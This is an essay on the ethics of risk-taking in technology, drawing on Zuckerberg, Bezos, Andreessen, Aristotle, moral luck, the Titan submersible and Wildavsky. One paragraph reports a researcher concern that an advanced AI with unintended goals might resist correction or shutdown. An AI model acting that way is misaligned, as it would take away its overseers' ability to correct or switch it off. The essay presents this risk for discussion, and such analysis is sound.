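# Is risk-taking in technology development a virtue? The "move fast" ethos and catastrophic harm

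## The "move fast" ethos and the claims it makes

"Move fast and break things" began as a motto among Facebook's programmers. It has become shorthand for an attitude common across the technology industry, which is to release a product early, accept that parts of it will fail, and fix the failures as they come to light. People who hold this view tend to treat a willingness to take risks as a merit in an engineer or a company. They add that caution has drawbacks too, since a useful product helps nobody while it is delayed. Their critics reply that the attitude grew up around faults in websites, which a programmer can often correct within hours, and that it gives poor guidance where a mistake could kill people or do irreversible damage. Artificial intelligence has sharpened the dispute, because some researchers think an advanced AI system could do harm from which humanity would never recover.

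### Facebook's motto

Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* traces the motto to the programmers who built Facebook, which opened to a small number of college students in 2004. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, introduced the motto to investors in February 2012, when the company filed to sell shares to the public and included his letter explaining how it worked as a company. By then the motto guided changes to a service with 845 million monthly users, according to Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012).

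In *Facebook IPO*, a letter printed by ABC News, Zuckerberg (2012) called Facebook's method "the Hacker Way". He defined hacking as building something quickly or testing the limits of what is possible. Engineers were to release small changes and learn from them instead of trying to get everything right at once. A testing framework let them try thousands of versions of the site at a time. Two of the five company values in the letter concern risk. Under "Move Fast", Zuckerberg argued that growing companies slow down because they fear mistakes more than lost opportunities, and that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. Under "Be Bold", he gave the saying "The riskiest thing is to take no risks."

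The two values rest on different arguments. The first is that when each change is small and engineers can withdraw it, an error does little harm and they can learn from it, so a team that makes more errors may well end up with the better product. The second is that inaction also carries risk, which may be high in a fast-changing market. That is a reason to compare acting with waiting, and either may be the better choice. Read literally, the saying about risk is false, since a company that turns down a reckless bet is usually safer. The failure Zuckerberg had in mind was also the company's own. As evidence, he listed successful products that came out of the company's hackathons, including its chat and video features, but he did not count the prototypes that never became products.

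Facebook dropped the motto in 2014. At a conference for outside developers that April, Zuckerberg replaced it with "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). His stated reason was practical rather than moral. The old motto was meant to make the company faster, but he said that fixing bugs "was slowing us down", as AP reported. Facebook also promised two years of stability for the core interfaces through which other companies' software used Facebook, and said it would fix all major bugs within 48 hours (The Next Web, 2014). Developers had complained that Facebook's updates broke their apps, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*, and the company wanted more of them to build on its platform.

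### Bezos's two kinds of decision

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, praised risk in his letter to shareholders for 2015, which the trade magazine Retail Week reprinted. He called failure and invention "inseparable twins" and wrote that anyone offered a ten percent chance of a hundredfold payoff should take the bet every time. Such a bet returns ten times the stake on average, although it loses nine times out of ten. Bezos compared this with baseball, where a swing can score at most four runs, whereas in business one swing can occasionally score a thousand, and a few such wins pay for many failed experiments.

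However, a company can take such a bet "every time" only if it survives the bets it loses. A firm that stakes everything on the first bet has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, while a firm that puts a small part of its money into each of twenty such bets, with independent outcomes, has about an 88 percent chance of winning at least one.

Bezos acknowledged the limit later in the same letter, where he divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions, or "one-way doors", are consequential and impossible or very difficult to reverse. He wanted these made slowly, after wide consultation. Type 2 decisions, or "two-way doors", can be reversed if the company dislikes the result, and he wanted small groups with good judgment to make them quickly. He complained that large organisations use the slow process for nearly everything and so stop inventing.

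In a footnote to the letter, reproduced in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, Bezos addresses the opposite mistake, remarking that companies that habitually rush their one-way decisions go extinct before they get large. He conceded that this introduces survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the companies that lasted. If bold companies that chose badly have vanished, the boldness of the famous survivors is weak evidence that boldness leads to success.

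Bezos repeated the distinction a year later on Amazon's site, where he asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His successor, Andy Jassy, still described it as a "long-held philosophy" in Amazon's letter for 2024. The rule against rushing irreversible decisions therefore comes from within the culture that made speed a value, rather than from critics of the motto. But Bezos wrote the rule for a company making decisions about its own business, and his test is whether the decision-maker can go back. A company can sometimes withdraw a product and return to its earlier position even though a person injured by the product cannot.

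### Andreessen's manifesto

Zuckerberg and Bezos were mainly giving management advice, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the same preference into a moral doctrine. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth, which has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He says that developed societies are losing population and that resources have sharp limits, so only technology can drive growth for ever. He concludes that advancing it is "one of the most virtuous things that we can do". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value, while the other 98 percent goes to everyone else. By this reckoning, innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. However, the figure covers only how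 the benefits are divided, not who bears the losses when a technology does harm.

The manifesto also lists qualities Andreessen admires, including ambition, aggression, bravery, courage and a belief "in risk, in leaps into the unknown". He ties them to the Greek idea of flourishing through excellence. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* also reads the text as praise of virtue, but objects to its overconfidence. The review notes that Andreessen claims a modest view of what people can know and plan, yet writes elsewhere as if science could master nature and rebuild society from first principles.

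He then names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include stagnation and what he calls a campaign of demoralisation, conducted under labels such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially hostile to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely. He argues that it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and that it did prevent the wide use of civilian nuclear power. His list of labels is broad enough to cover Bezos's slow procedure for one-way doors, which is a form of risk management, and Andreessen's text makes no comparable exception for decisions that nobody can reverse.

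Andreessen argues, in his best-known charge, that any slowing of AI will cost lives because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Letting people die whom AI would have saved, he says, "is a form of murder". If a rule delays a life-saving medical system by two years, the patients it would have saved in that time are victims of the delay, and an honest defence of the rule has to count them. But murder ordinarily involves an intention to kill, which a regulator who delays a product rarely has. Andreessen also gives no estimate of the lives at stake.

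Fortune (2023) identified a larger gap in the manifesto's argument when it asked about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end. If faster development would save some people and kill others, the case for speed depends on comparing the two, which the manifesto never does. Fortune's other objection, that it doubted anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, is weaker. An open letter in March 2023 had asked for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and a pause on general-purpose systems would also hold back whatever those systems might have done for medicine.

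### Three claims in one slogan

Together, these texts make three claims about risk-taking. The first is that people who take risks get better results over time than people who avoid them. The second is that risk-taking is morally permissible, so the people it exposes to harm have no legitimate complaint. The third is that it expresses good character. A reader who accepts any one of these claims can easily end up accepting the others, because the word "bold" suits all three.

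Facebook's trouble with outside developers shows that the benefits and harms of moving fast can fall on different people. By the end of 2011, according to Facebook, developers had connected more than seven million apps and websites to its platform. An update could give the company a new feature while breaking a small firm's app.

In the first case, a manager has promised developers a month's notice. She breaks the promise because she does not care what happens to them, and the feature attracts enough new users to cover every cost. Although the risk succeeded, it was wrong to take it, and taking it did not reflect well on her.

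In the second case, all the affected developers have volunteered to test unfinished software and know that it may fail. The engineer releases the update mainly because he is afraid of looking timid to his colleagues. It fails, and the team loses weeks repairing it. Nobody has grounds to complain, but the risk turned out badly and taking it was not admirable.

In the third case, an engineer believes on good evidence that users' private messages are exposed, and she risks her job to release a fix immediately. She turns out to be wrong. The release loses the company money and wrongs developers, who had a right to notice before it broke their apps. She still showed courage and concern for others. Some philosophers would say that her reasonable belief also made the act permissible. They would be judging it by the evidence she had rather than by what the developers were owed.

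Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Testing whether risk-taking pays requires records of results that include the companies that failed. Whether it is permissible depends on who might be harmed, what they agreed to and what anyone owes them. Supporters of permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear, need to address those questions as well as show economic success. Whether risk-taking reflects good character depends on motive and judgment, and the same daring act may show courage or what Aristotle called rashness, the vice of too much confidence or too little fear. Zuckerberg's letter argues mostly that risk-taking pays. Andreessen asserts all three claims, but most of his evidence, on growth, prices and living standards, bears on the first.

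### Kinds of harm, and the dispute about AI

In ordinary speech, a risk is any chance of harm. Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly, for choices where the person choosing can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and use "uncertainty" when she can't. Bezos's ten percent bet is a risk in this narrower sense. The first release of a new kind of technology usually involves uncertainty, because there are no similar past releases from which to estimate the odds.

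A harm is recoverable if the affected people or society can later return to roughly their earlier prospects, as they normally can after an app breaks. An irrecoverable harm permanently removes prospects, and no later success can repair or compensate for it. Such a harm need not be large. De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, two academics who criticised the motto a year after ChatGPT's release, describe the algorithms that the Dutch welfare system used to detect fraud. The system treated ethnic origin and nationality as signs of risk, and the authorities demanded hundreds of thousands of euros from people who had made a simple mistake on a form. Some of those people had taken their own lives by the time the full problem came to light. Their deaths were an irrecoverable harm, even though a government can withdraw software of this kind.

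An existential catastrophe is the extreme case: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

A repairable harm may continue for years if nobody can find its cause. De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu give the example of algorithms that advise American judges on bail. The algorithms were supposed to reduce racial bias, but fewer black defendants went free, and engineers repeatedly released new versions that didn't help. It took until 2019, by their account 17 years after the system was introduced, for a researcher to find that judges tended to overrule the advice when it did not fit their stereotypes. Quick repair requires quick diagnosis, which is easier for a faulty button on a website than for software that works through other people's decisions.

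The assumption that mistakes can be repaired quickly still carried over to AI. In 2023, as companies hurried to answer ChatGPT, a Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email, reported by The New York Times, that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". The World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* repeats the remark and compares the result to a debt that one party runs up and another usually pays. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time, have a more careful version of the same idea called iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and using what they learn from each to make the next safer. Both versions work only if someone can still fix the problems after release.

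Some researchers doubt that AI developers will always be able to correct a mistake after making it. Developers train AI systems on examples and feedback, but they cannot yet reliably check what goals a system has acquired. If a system surpassed people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and its goals differed from the ones its developers intended, it might resist correction because correction would keep it from reaching its goals. Developers could then no longer rely on the usual remedy of switching it off and releasing a better version. Some also worry that people might use a capable system to make a weapon such as an engineered virus. An open letter of March 2023, which thousands of people signed, warned of a "loss of control of our civilization".

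Others think this unlikely. Some doubt that AI systems will have both the abilities and the motives it would require, and some expect dangerous failures to appear first in small forms that developers can notice and correct. A World Economic Forum author reports that another group argued the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already under way, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Even so, she saw little disagreement among AI ethicists that development needed to slow down.

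## When taking a risk is courageous and when it is rash

Andreessen's manifesto treats a readiness to take risks as a sign of courage. Philosophers have examined that link since ancient Greece in virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from character instead of rules or results. Their usual answer is that taking risks is neither a virtue nor a vice in itself. Boldness deserves praise only if the danger was worth facing and the person had some basis for confidence.

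### Aristotle on courage

Aristotle gives the classic account of courage in book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross, 1908). He describes courage as a mean, or middle state, with regard to fear and confidence. A brave person fears the right things, from the right motive, in the right way and at the right time, and feels confidence under the same conditions. How much fear is appropriate therefore depends on the danger, so the mean is not a fixed, moderate amount of either feeling.

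Courage involves both fear and confidence, so a person can be too bold by fearing too little or by being too confident. Aristotle says the first fault has no name, but that someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be "a sort of madman". He reserves "rash" for people who are too confident about things that really are terrible. Later writers often call both faults rashness, but the distinction is useful because an engineer may be properly afraid of deep water and still put too much trust in a faulty gauge.

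Aristotle adds that the rash want to look brave, so they imitate brave people where they can. They wish for danger before it comes but draw back when it arrives, while the brave are quiet beforehand and keen when they act. This is too simple as psychology, since some rash people hold their ground to the end.

The purpose of facing a danger also matters. For Aristotle, a brave person stands firm because it is noble to do so, or because it would be shameful not to, and someone who seeks death to escape from poverty or love is not brave. He lists five states that people mistake for courage. Citizen-soldiers, who fight for honour and to avoid disgrace, come closest to true courage. Professional soldiers seem brave because experience has taught them which alarms are false, but they run when the enemy outnumbers them. Some people act from anger. Sanguine people are confident because they have often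 won before, and ignorant people do not know that they are in danger.

Sanguine people are easy to recognise in business. A founder whose last three companies succeeded may feel sure that the fourth will too, although past successes provide little information about a new kind of danger.

Aristotle thinks courage in the strict sense concerns death in battle, which he considers the greatest and noblest danger. He remarks that some people who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence, and that they are called "brave" only because they resemble brave people. Few modern readers would reserve courage for soldiers, but an investor who is relaxed about losing money still has not shown how he would behave when facing a worse danger.

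No rule determines how much fear is appropriate in a given situation, so Aristotle leaves that judgment to practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what is good and to judge what to do in a particular case. He devotes much of book VI to practical wisdom and distinguishes it from cleverness, the skill of finding the means to whatever goal one already has. A clever engineer can work out how to get an untested machine into service by the summer, but deciding whether it should carry people requires practical wisdom.

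### Judging the decision instead of the result

Aristotle was mainly writing about people who face danger themselves. Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, apply his ethics to people whose choices endanger others. They argue that we should morally judge the decision to take a risk and the reasons for it, because the person controls the decision but not the result. In one of their examples, a parent bets half her salary on the horses instead of spending it on her children's food and utility bills. She is irresponsible and uncaring even if the horse wins and the family becomes rich.

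Whether a risk is courageous or rash depends on more than the size of the possible harm. A lorry driver and someone who plays Russian roulette on an unknowing victim both knowingly expose another person to a chance of death. Yet if a child runs in front of a well-maintained lorry that is being driven carefully, hardly anyone thinks the driver did wrong. Athanassoulis and Ross explain the difference partly by who accepts and shares the risk, and partly by the reasons for taking it. Road transport brings people things they need, and the driver has done what he can to limit the danger. The roulette player wants excitement, and he is callous even if the chamber is empty.

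They also offer a few generalisations, but warn that none replaces a close look at the case. People should be more reluctant to risk severe, lasting and widespread harm than minor harm to a few, even when the severe harm is very unlikely. A risk is harder to defend if there is a safer way to reach the same goal. Some outcomes are so bad that nobody, or almost nobody, should risk them. Their example is a nuclear accident, but they concede that climate change has complicated it, because the fossil-fuel alternative now looks more dangerous than it once did.

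A person can go wrong in how she describes a situation to herself, before she starts weighing her options. Athanassoulis and Ross imagine a woman who puts her handbag down in a café and has it stolen. She can say that she lost the bag or that someone stole it. Both statements are true, but they point to different people as responsible. Similarly, managers who call a first trial a product launch make it easier to overlook what they do not yet know.

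The main weakness of this approach is that it offers no procedure for deciding which risks to take. Athanassoulis and Ross admit that a formula would be convenient, according to STRUCTURE, a magazine for engineers. Advice to choose as a virtuous person would is little help when two experienced and decent managers disagree. Athanassoulis and Ross also define risk in a way that assumes the decision-maker can roughly estimate how likely each outcome is, which the builder of a new kind of machine often can't do. Even so, by this standard a manager who never looked at the available evidence, or who endangered others for a trivial purpose, clearly chose badly, whatever happened next. When nobody can estimate the odds, a manager with good judgment would probably begin with a test that doesn't put anyone in danger.

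### Fear and hope about new technology

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has adapted the old virtues to a time of rapid technical change. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* lists her twelve "technomoral virtues," which include courage, humility, care and wisdom. She defines courage as "intelligent fear and hope" about the dangers and opportunities of technology.

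In her definition of courage, Vallor replaces Aristotle's confidence with hope. The change is smaller than it looks, because Aristotle calls confidence the mark of a hopeful disposition, but it does extend courage from standing firm in an emergency to a lasting attitude towards the future. By her definition, someone who sees only the dangers of a new medicine, or only its promise, lacks courage. A developer who feels no fear about a powerful new system is therefore not especially brave, and may simply not understand what he is building. Vallor's account of humility supports this reading, since it includes giving up the blind faith that new technology must lead to human mastery.

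A review of Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes her for sometimes exaggerating how much is new. Technology has always shaped human activity, and courage meant one thing to a person steering a canoe by the stars and another to a passenger on an airliner. The historical point is fair, but it doesn't undermine her definition of courage. If each technology has changed what courage requires, people have to work out again what it requires of those who build AI, and a reputation for boldness earned by building websites doesn't settle that question.

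### The case for boldness in builders

The economist Deirdre McCloskey makes the best case that commercial boldness can be a virtue. In *The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006), she argues that commercial life has its own forms of seven traditional virtues: prudence, temperance, justice, courage, love, faith and hope. Commercial courage means venturing on new ways of doing business, overcoming the fear of change and resisting despair.

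Aristotle describes the coward as a despairing person who fears everything. Suppose a chemist has good evidence that her cheap water filter works, but shelves it because she dreads ridicule and the loss of some savings. The filter endangers nobody, so her fear is out of proportion, and because of it people go without cleaner water. Another chemist loses money on two versions, puts up with the ridicule and keeps working on a third. She has shown a real virtue, and a society that treated every failed product as a disgrace would probably see less of it.

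McCloskey goes further in her essay *Bourgeois Virtues?*, arguing that capitalism nourishes the virtues. She quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that a new kind of entrepreneur could win the confidence of customers and workers only through highly developed ethical qualities. That may often be true over a long career. But an entrepreneur can also win confidence by concealing faults, and if the faults are serious enough, customers may find out too late.

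McCloskey also denies that courage is enough. In another essay, she recalls that Winston Churchill praised Mussolini in 1937 for courage, comprehension, self-control and perseverance. She adds his hope for a new Roman Empire and counts five of her seven virtues in him, with love and justice missing. She concludes that "Five out of seven doesn't make it." She considers an unbalanced set of virtues a sin, in a commercial society as much as in a political leader. Anyone who relies on McCloskey to defend bold builders therefore also has to show that the builders treat other people justly and care what happens to them.

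### Staking other people's safety

The chemist with the water filter risked her own savings and pride. It is less clear that anyone can be courageous with other people's lives. Aristotle describes courage as a way of handling one's own fear. A shipbuilder who stays ashore while others test his boat may be decisive or merely indifferent, but he faces no danger himself.

Courage can accompany a decision to endanger someone else, but the danger to that person is not what makes the decision courageous. People call a surgeon brave for attempting a dangerous operation because she is willing to accept the blame and live with the death if it fails, in order to help a patient who would otherwise die. If she operated mainly to build her reputation, the patient would face the same odds, but people would no longer admire her. Endangering someone else needs a separate justification, usually that person's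 benefit and agreement.

Aristotle also says that a man who fears an insult to his wife and children is not a coward. By the same reasoning, an engineer who delays a release for fear that it might injure strangers is not being timid, and if her employer punishes delay, she has probably shown some courage. She may still exaggerate the danger, in which case her judgment is at fault and the delay itself harms people.

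### Whether success can justify a gamble

Technologists often defend a past gamble by pointing out that it turned out well. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued for something close to this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes his example, loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin feels some responsibility towards his family and is reasonably happy with them, but he leaves them for a life of painting without knowing whether he will become a great painter. Williams argues that the choice can be justified only if he succeeds, so rational justification is partly a matter of luck. He also thought that the kind of failure matters. An injury on the journey would not settle whether the project was a mistake, but a lack of talent would show that it was.

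In a reply, Thomas Nagel doubted that the example shows anything about morality. He argued that if success does not let Gauguin justify himself to others, and affects only how he feels about his own life, those feelings need not be moral. His objection applies with more force to a builder whose product endangers the public, because a person whose life the builder risked without good reason still has a complaint, even if the gamble succeeds and the builder is glad he took it.

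Nagel did think that luck enters moral judgment in other ways, and that this is a deep problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains, most people find it plausible that they should be judged only for what depends on factors they control, yet they also judge by results. Suppose two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Many people would blame that driver more, although the drivers differ only in their luck. Nagel called this resultant luck. He pointed out that luck also affects the situations people face, their characters and the causes of their actions. If moral judgment had to exclude all of it, almost nothing would be left to judge, and he concluded that the problem in a sense has no solution.

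Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, reply that a person can be responsible for more without being more blameworthy. The driver who hit the child is responsible for a death and the other driver is not, but they were equally negligent. Suppose two companies release the same untested product on the same evidence, and one company's product works while the other's kills a customer. The second company is responsible for a death, but its managers made no worse a decision than the first company's managers. This may not solve Nagel's general problem, but it shows that success cannot turn a reckless decision into a good one.

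Still, if a machine works a thousand times, its critics have probably overestimated the danger, and its builders may have known something the critics did not. A record of success is much weaker evidence when there have been few trials, or when each use damages the machine a little.

### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,300 metres on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people aboard died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was chief executive of the submersible's operator, OceanGate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the tragedy preventable. The Titan had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium end sections, and no recognised organisation had certified or inspected it. Other operators followed established deep-sea protocols, which had helped give commercial submersibles a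 strong safety record.

Warnings reached Rush over several years. Specialists at a Marine Technology Society meeting in 2017 doubted that a carbon-fibre hull could withstand deep dives, and a draft letter of March 2018 warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The society never formally sent the letter, but Rush saw the draft and called the chairman of its submersibles committee to complain. People inside the company objected too. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes a transcript of a January 2018 meeting with David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, at which Rush said there had to be "some confidence in senior management". OceanGate fired Lochridge, who filed a whistleblower complaint.

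In April 2019 an experienced submersible operator joined a test dive in the Bahamas and heard loud cracking from the hull. He told Rush roughly where the noise came from and warned him by email that a crack could spread. Rush kept diving to collect more data. The director of engineering then refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition, and in May an inspection found a large crack. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, OceanGate still used the hull for at least one more crewed dive before retiring it. Rush fired the director, reportedly after telling him that someone had to take responsibility and that it would not be Rush. In a letter to customers, OceanGate blamed the cancelled expedition on the withdrawal of a ship and did not mention the crack.

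The replacement hull also showed warning signs. OceanGate had fitted it with a monitoring system that recorded sounds and strain, and Rush said the system would alert the crew before anything failed. During the 2022 expedition it recorded significant acoustic events, and investigators concluded that its data indicated a significant structural failure. The company did not inspect the hull properly, and it left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter without accepting a $1,750 quote for a protective cover. Rush also left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season, so the company had no engineering director who could refuse to approve a dive.

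In Rush's defence, a new material has no record until someone uses it, and experts in older designs can be too attached to them. In 2019, staff noticed worrying data from the first hull, and the company eventually stopped using that hull. The investigators also knew the outcome, which tends to make earlier warnings look clearer than they did at the time. But OceanGate's own case for safety depended on someone reading the monitoring data and having the authority to stop. By 2023 Rush had weakened both protections, so the decision to dive would have been just as bad if the Titan had come back safely.

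OceanGate's purpose does not justify the risk it took with the Titan either. The Coast Guard could not find any significant scientific data that the company had released from the 2022 expedition, and the company did not prepare the Titan's water-sampling bottle for the final dive. It did have serious money problems. Rush had advanced it $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and it had spent customers' fees on running costs.

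Rush deserves some credit for sharing the danger, which many executives never do. His presence aboard is good evidence that he believed the hull would hold, but it does not show that he had good reason to believe it. Aristotle expected rash people to draw back from real danger, and Rush didn't. He more closely resembles Aristotle's sanguine people, who feel safe because they have survived danger before and think that nothing can hurt them. The Titan's earlier dives were poor grounds for that confidence, since repeated dives can fatigue a hull.

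Rush's willingness to risk his own life also could not substitute for his passengers' willingness to risk theirs. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists" and had them sign a liability waiver only after they had paid and travelled to the port. The waiver gave some warning, as it mentioned death and called the vessel experimental. But Rush had also presented the Titan as indestructible, and investigators found that this gave passengers a false sense of safety. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO* reports that investigators thought Rush would probably have faced criminal charges had he survived.

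None of this is an argument against inventing new submersibles. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the U.S. Coast Guard's inquiry, said he wanted stronger oversight while "still providing a pathway for innovation" (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

### The objection that only outcomes matter

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, could accept this verdict on Rush and still think it matters little. If a decision might kill millions of people, the public needs to know how likely that is and what would make it less likely. Whether the person deciding is brave or vain seems unimportant by comparison. A company's character does not determine whether its technology will do harm, since even a conscientious company may cause a disaster.

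Much of this is right. An engineer's character does not change the strength of a hull. Athanassoulis and Ross also make consequentialism too easy to criticize when they describe it as judging risks by whether the harm occurred. A consequentialist can judge a decision by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, using only what the decision-maker could have known at the time. She can condemn the Russian roulette player whether or not the gun fires. Athanassoulis and Ross acknowledge that a sophisticated consequentialism might incorporate their insights.

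But someone has to estimate the probabilities. Road accidents have long public records, while estimates for a new technology depend heavily on whether its builders look for bad news and keep colleagues who will report it. OceanGate's instruments had recorded evidence of serious damage, and the company took no action. A calculation that relied on Rush's confidence would probably have favoured the dive. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to care about character, especially where a first mistake would leave no chance to correct the estimate.

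In 2019 an engineer at OceanGate kept the company's first Titan submersible hull from going to the Titanic by refusing to approve it. This worked because OceanGate needed his approval, but that protection was gone once Stockton Rush, the chief executive, had fired him and later left the post empty. Independent inspectors whom Rush could not dismiss would have been a better safeguard than another brave employee.

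Virtue ethics has a more serious difficulty with the largest dangers. People acquire practical wisdom through practice, reflection and the example of others who judge well. Surgeons and submersible pilots can learn this way because their fields have a record of successes and failures. Nobody has that kind of experience with human extinction. Someone with excellent judgment about ships or software may have no reliable sense of how much to fear it, and conscientious people who work on AI disagree widely about this.

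## Why progress is said to need errors

People make mistakes as they learn to judge danger through practice. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based his theory of safety on this. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies learn to be safe mainly by trying things, and that a society that forbids risky trials ends up in more danger. Much of the later writing in favour of fast innovation draws on his book.

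### Wildavsky's argument

Wildavsky had sketched the theory nine years earlier, days after a reactor overheated at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view that a policy of no risk is the riskiest of all. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. If they run fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults remain.

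Wildavsky opposed a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids any new activity without a guarantee against harm. To give that guarantee, an inventor would have to rule out every possible accident, and critics can always imagine another. He thought the steam engine would have failed this test.

Wildavsky's book rests the argument on three premises, according to the sociologist James Short's critical review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990). The first is that nobody can ever be certain of the consequences of an action. The second is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so banning a dangerous thing also removes whatever protection it gave. The third, Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice," is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, a market can adapt to new conditions because individual firms try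 products that may ruin them.

The second premise has the most practical examples. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the book, points out that costly precautions raise the price of airline tickets, so more people travel between cities by car, which is more dangerous. Safety equipment can also cause accidents. Nichols and Wildavsky observe in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create a new threat.

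Wildavsky concluded from these premises that banning unproven technology harms people. Suppose an old type of heater kills ten people a year, and a new type would kill three. A regulator who keeps the new heater off the market until its maker proves it harmless lets seven more people die each year. But before the trial, nobody knows whether the new heater will kill three people or thirty. Wildavsky's answer was to take the unknown "in small doses", because a few hundred heaters would reveal a serious fault while harming far fewer people than a million would.

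### Resilience and anticipation

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, from resilience, which is the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight because it depends on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that people can use on problems nobody expected.

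Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, as with a childhood disease that has a good vaccine. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he thought anticipation would probably waste resources or do harm. He also wanted variety, because a society with several sources of energy can lose one and carry on. Although he opposed a ban on nuclear power, he wrote in 1979 that he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry.

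His main evidence was that rich, technologically advanced societies are healthier than poor ones. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that infant deaths in the United States fell from 140 per thousand births in 1900 to 7 in 2002. They also cite the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

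Wildavsky inferred that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that people live longer partly because governments monitored public health and acted early. The trend therefore reflects anticipation as well as resilience. It also combines the effects of all new technologies, which can save lives overall even if one of them kills many people, so a regulator cannot tell from it whether to allow the next one.

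Short also doubts Wildavsky's expectation that firms will learn from their errors. If a company hides a fault because hiding it is temporarily cheaper than fixing it, nobody else learns from the trial.

### The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

Wildavsky explained why trials matter but not how a government should decide about a particular one. The philosopher Max More tried to supply a procedure for this, which he meant to replace the precautionary principle. He drafted it in 2004 and revised it a year later, according to the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium.

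*The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to restrict a technology. It requires decision-makers to consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and to estimate what society would lose by giving up the technology. They must treat natural and man-made risks alike, so that a death from infection counts as much as a death from a new drug. Any restriction must be proportionate to the probable harm, and the decision must be reviewed once conditions may have changed.

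This procedure is more demanding than a general preference for boldness, because someone who applied it honestly would sometimes restrict a technology. More allows restrictions only where a harm is both severe and significantly probable. He ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and proven threats above hypothetical ones, but he also gives irreversible or persistent effects priority over passing ones. A catastrophe that has never happened is hypothetical and hard to assign a probability, so most of these rules would put it last, while the rule about irreversible effects would put it near the top. He does not explain which rule should take priority.

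Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, proposed making the preference for trials a legal default. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) would let governments restrict a new technology in advance only if someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. He relies on education, social norms, voluntary standards and existing injury law to deal with other problems, and expects people to adapt to most of the rest.

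Thierer also gives the internet as an example. Until about 1990 the American government restricted its commercial use. In 1982, sending email for profit over the internet's predecessor was illegal, according to a handbook for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thierer says the officials responsible probably meant well and could not have imagined what they were preventing. Online shops, search engines and social networks appeared within a few years of the restrictions ending.

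The example shows how large an unseen loss can be, but it comes from a technology whose early failures seldom injured anyone. Thierer wants to extend the same default to cars, drones and medical devices. He asks for evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before governments preemptively restrict a technology. If a harm has never occurred, nobody can meet that standard until someone has been harmed. This may be acceptable if the first victims are few and the harm stops with them.

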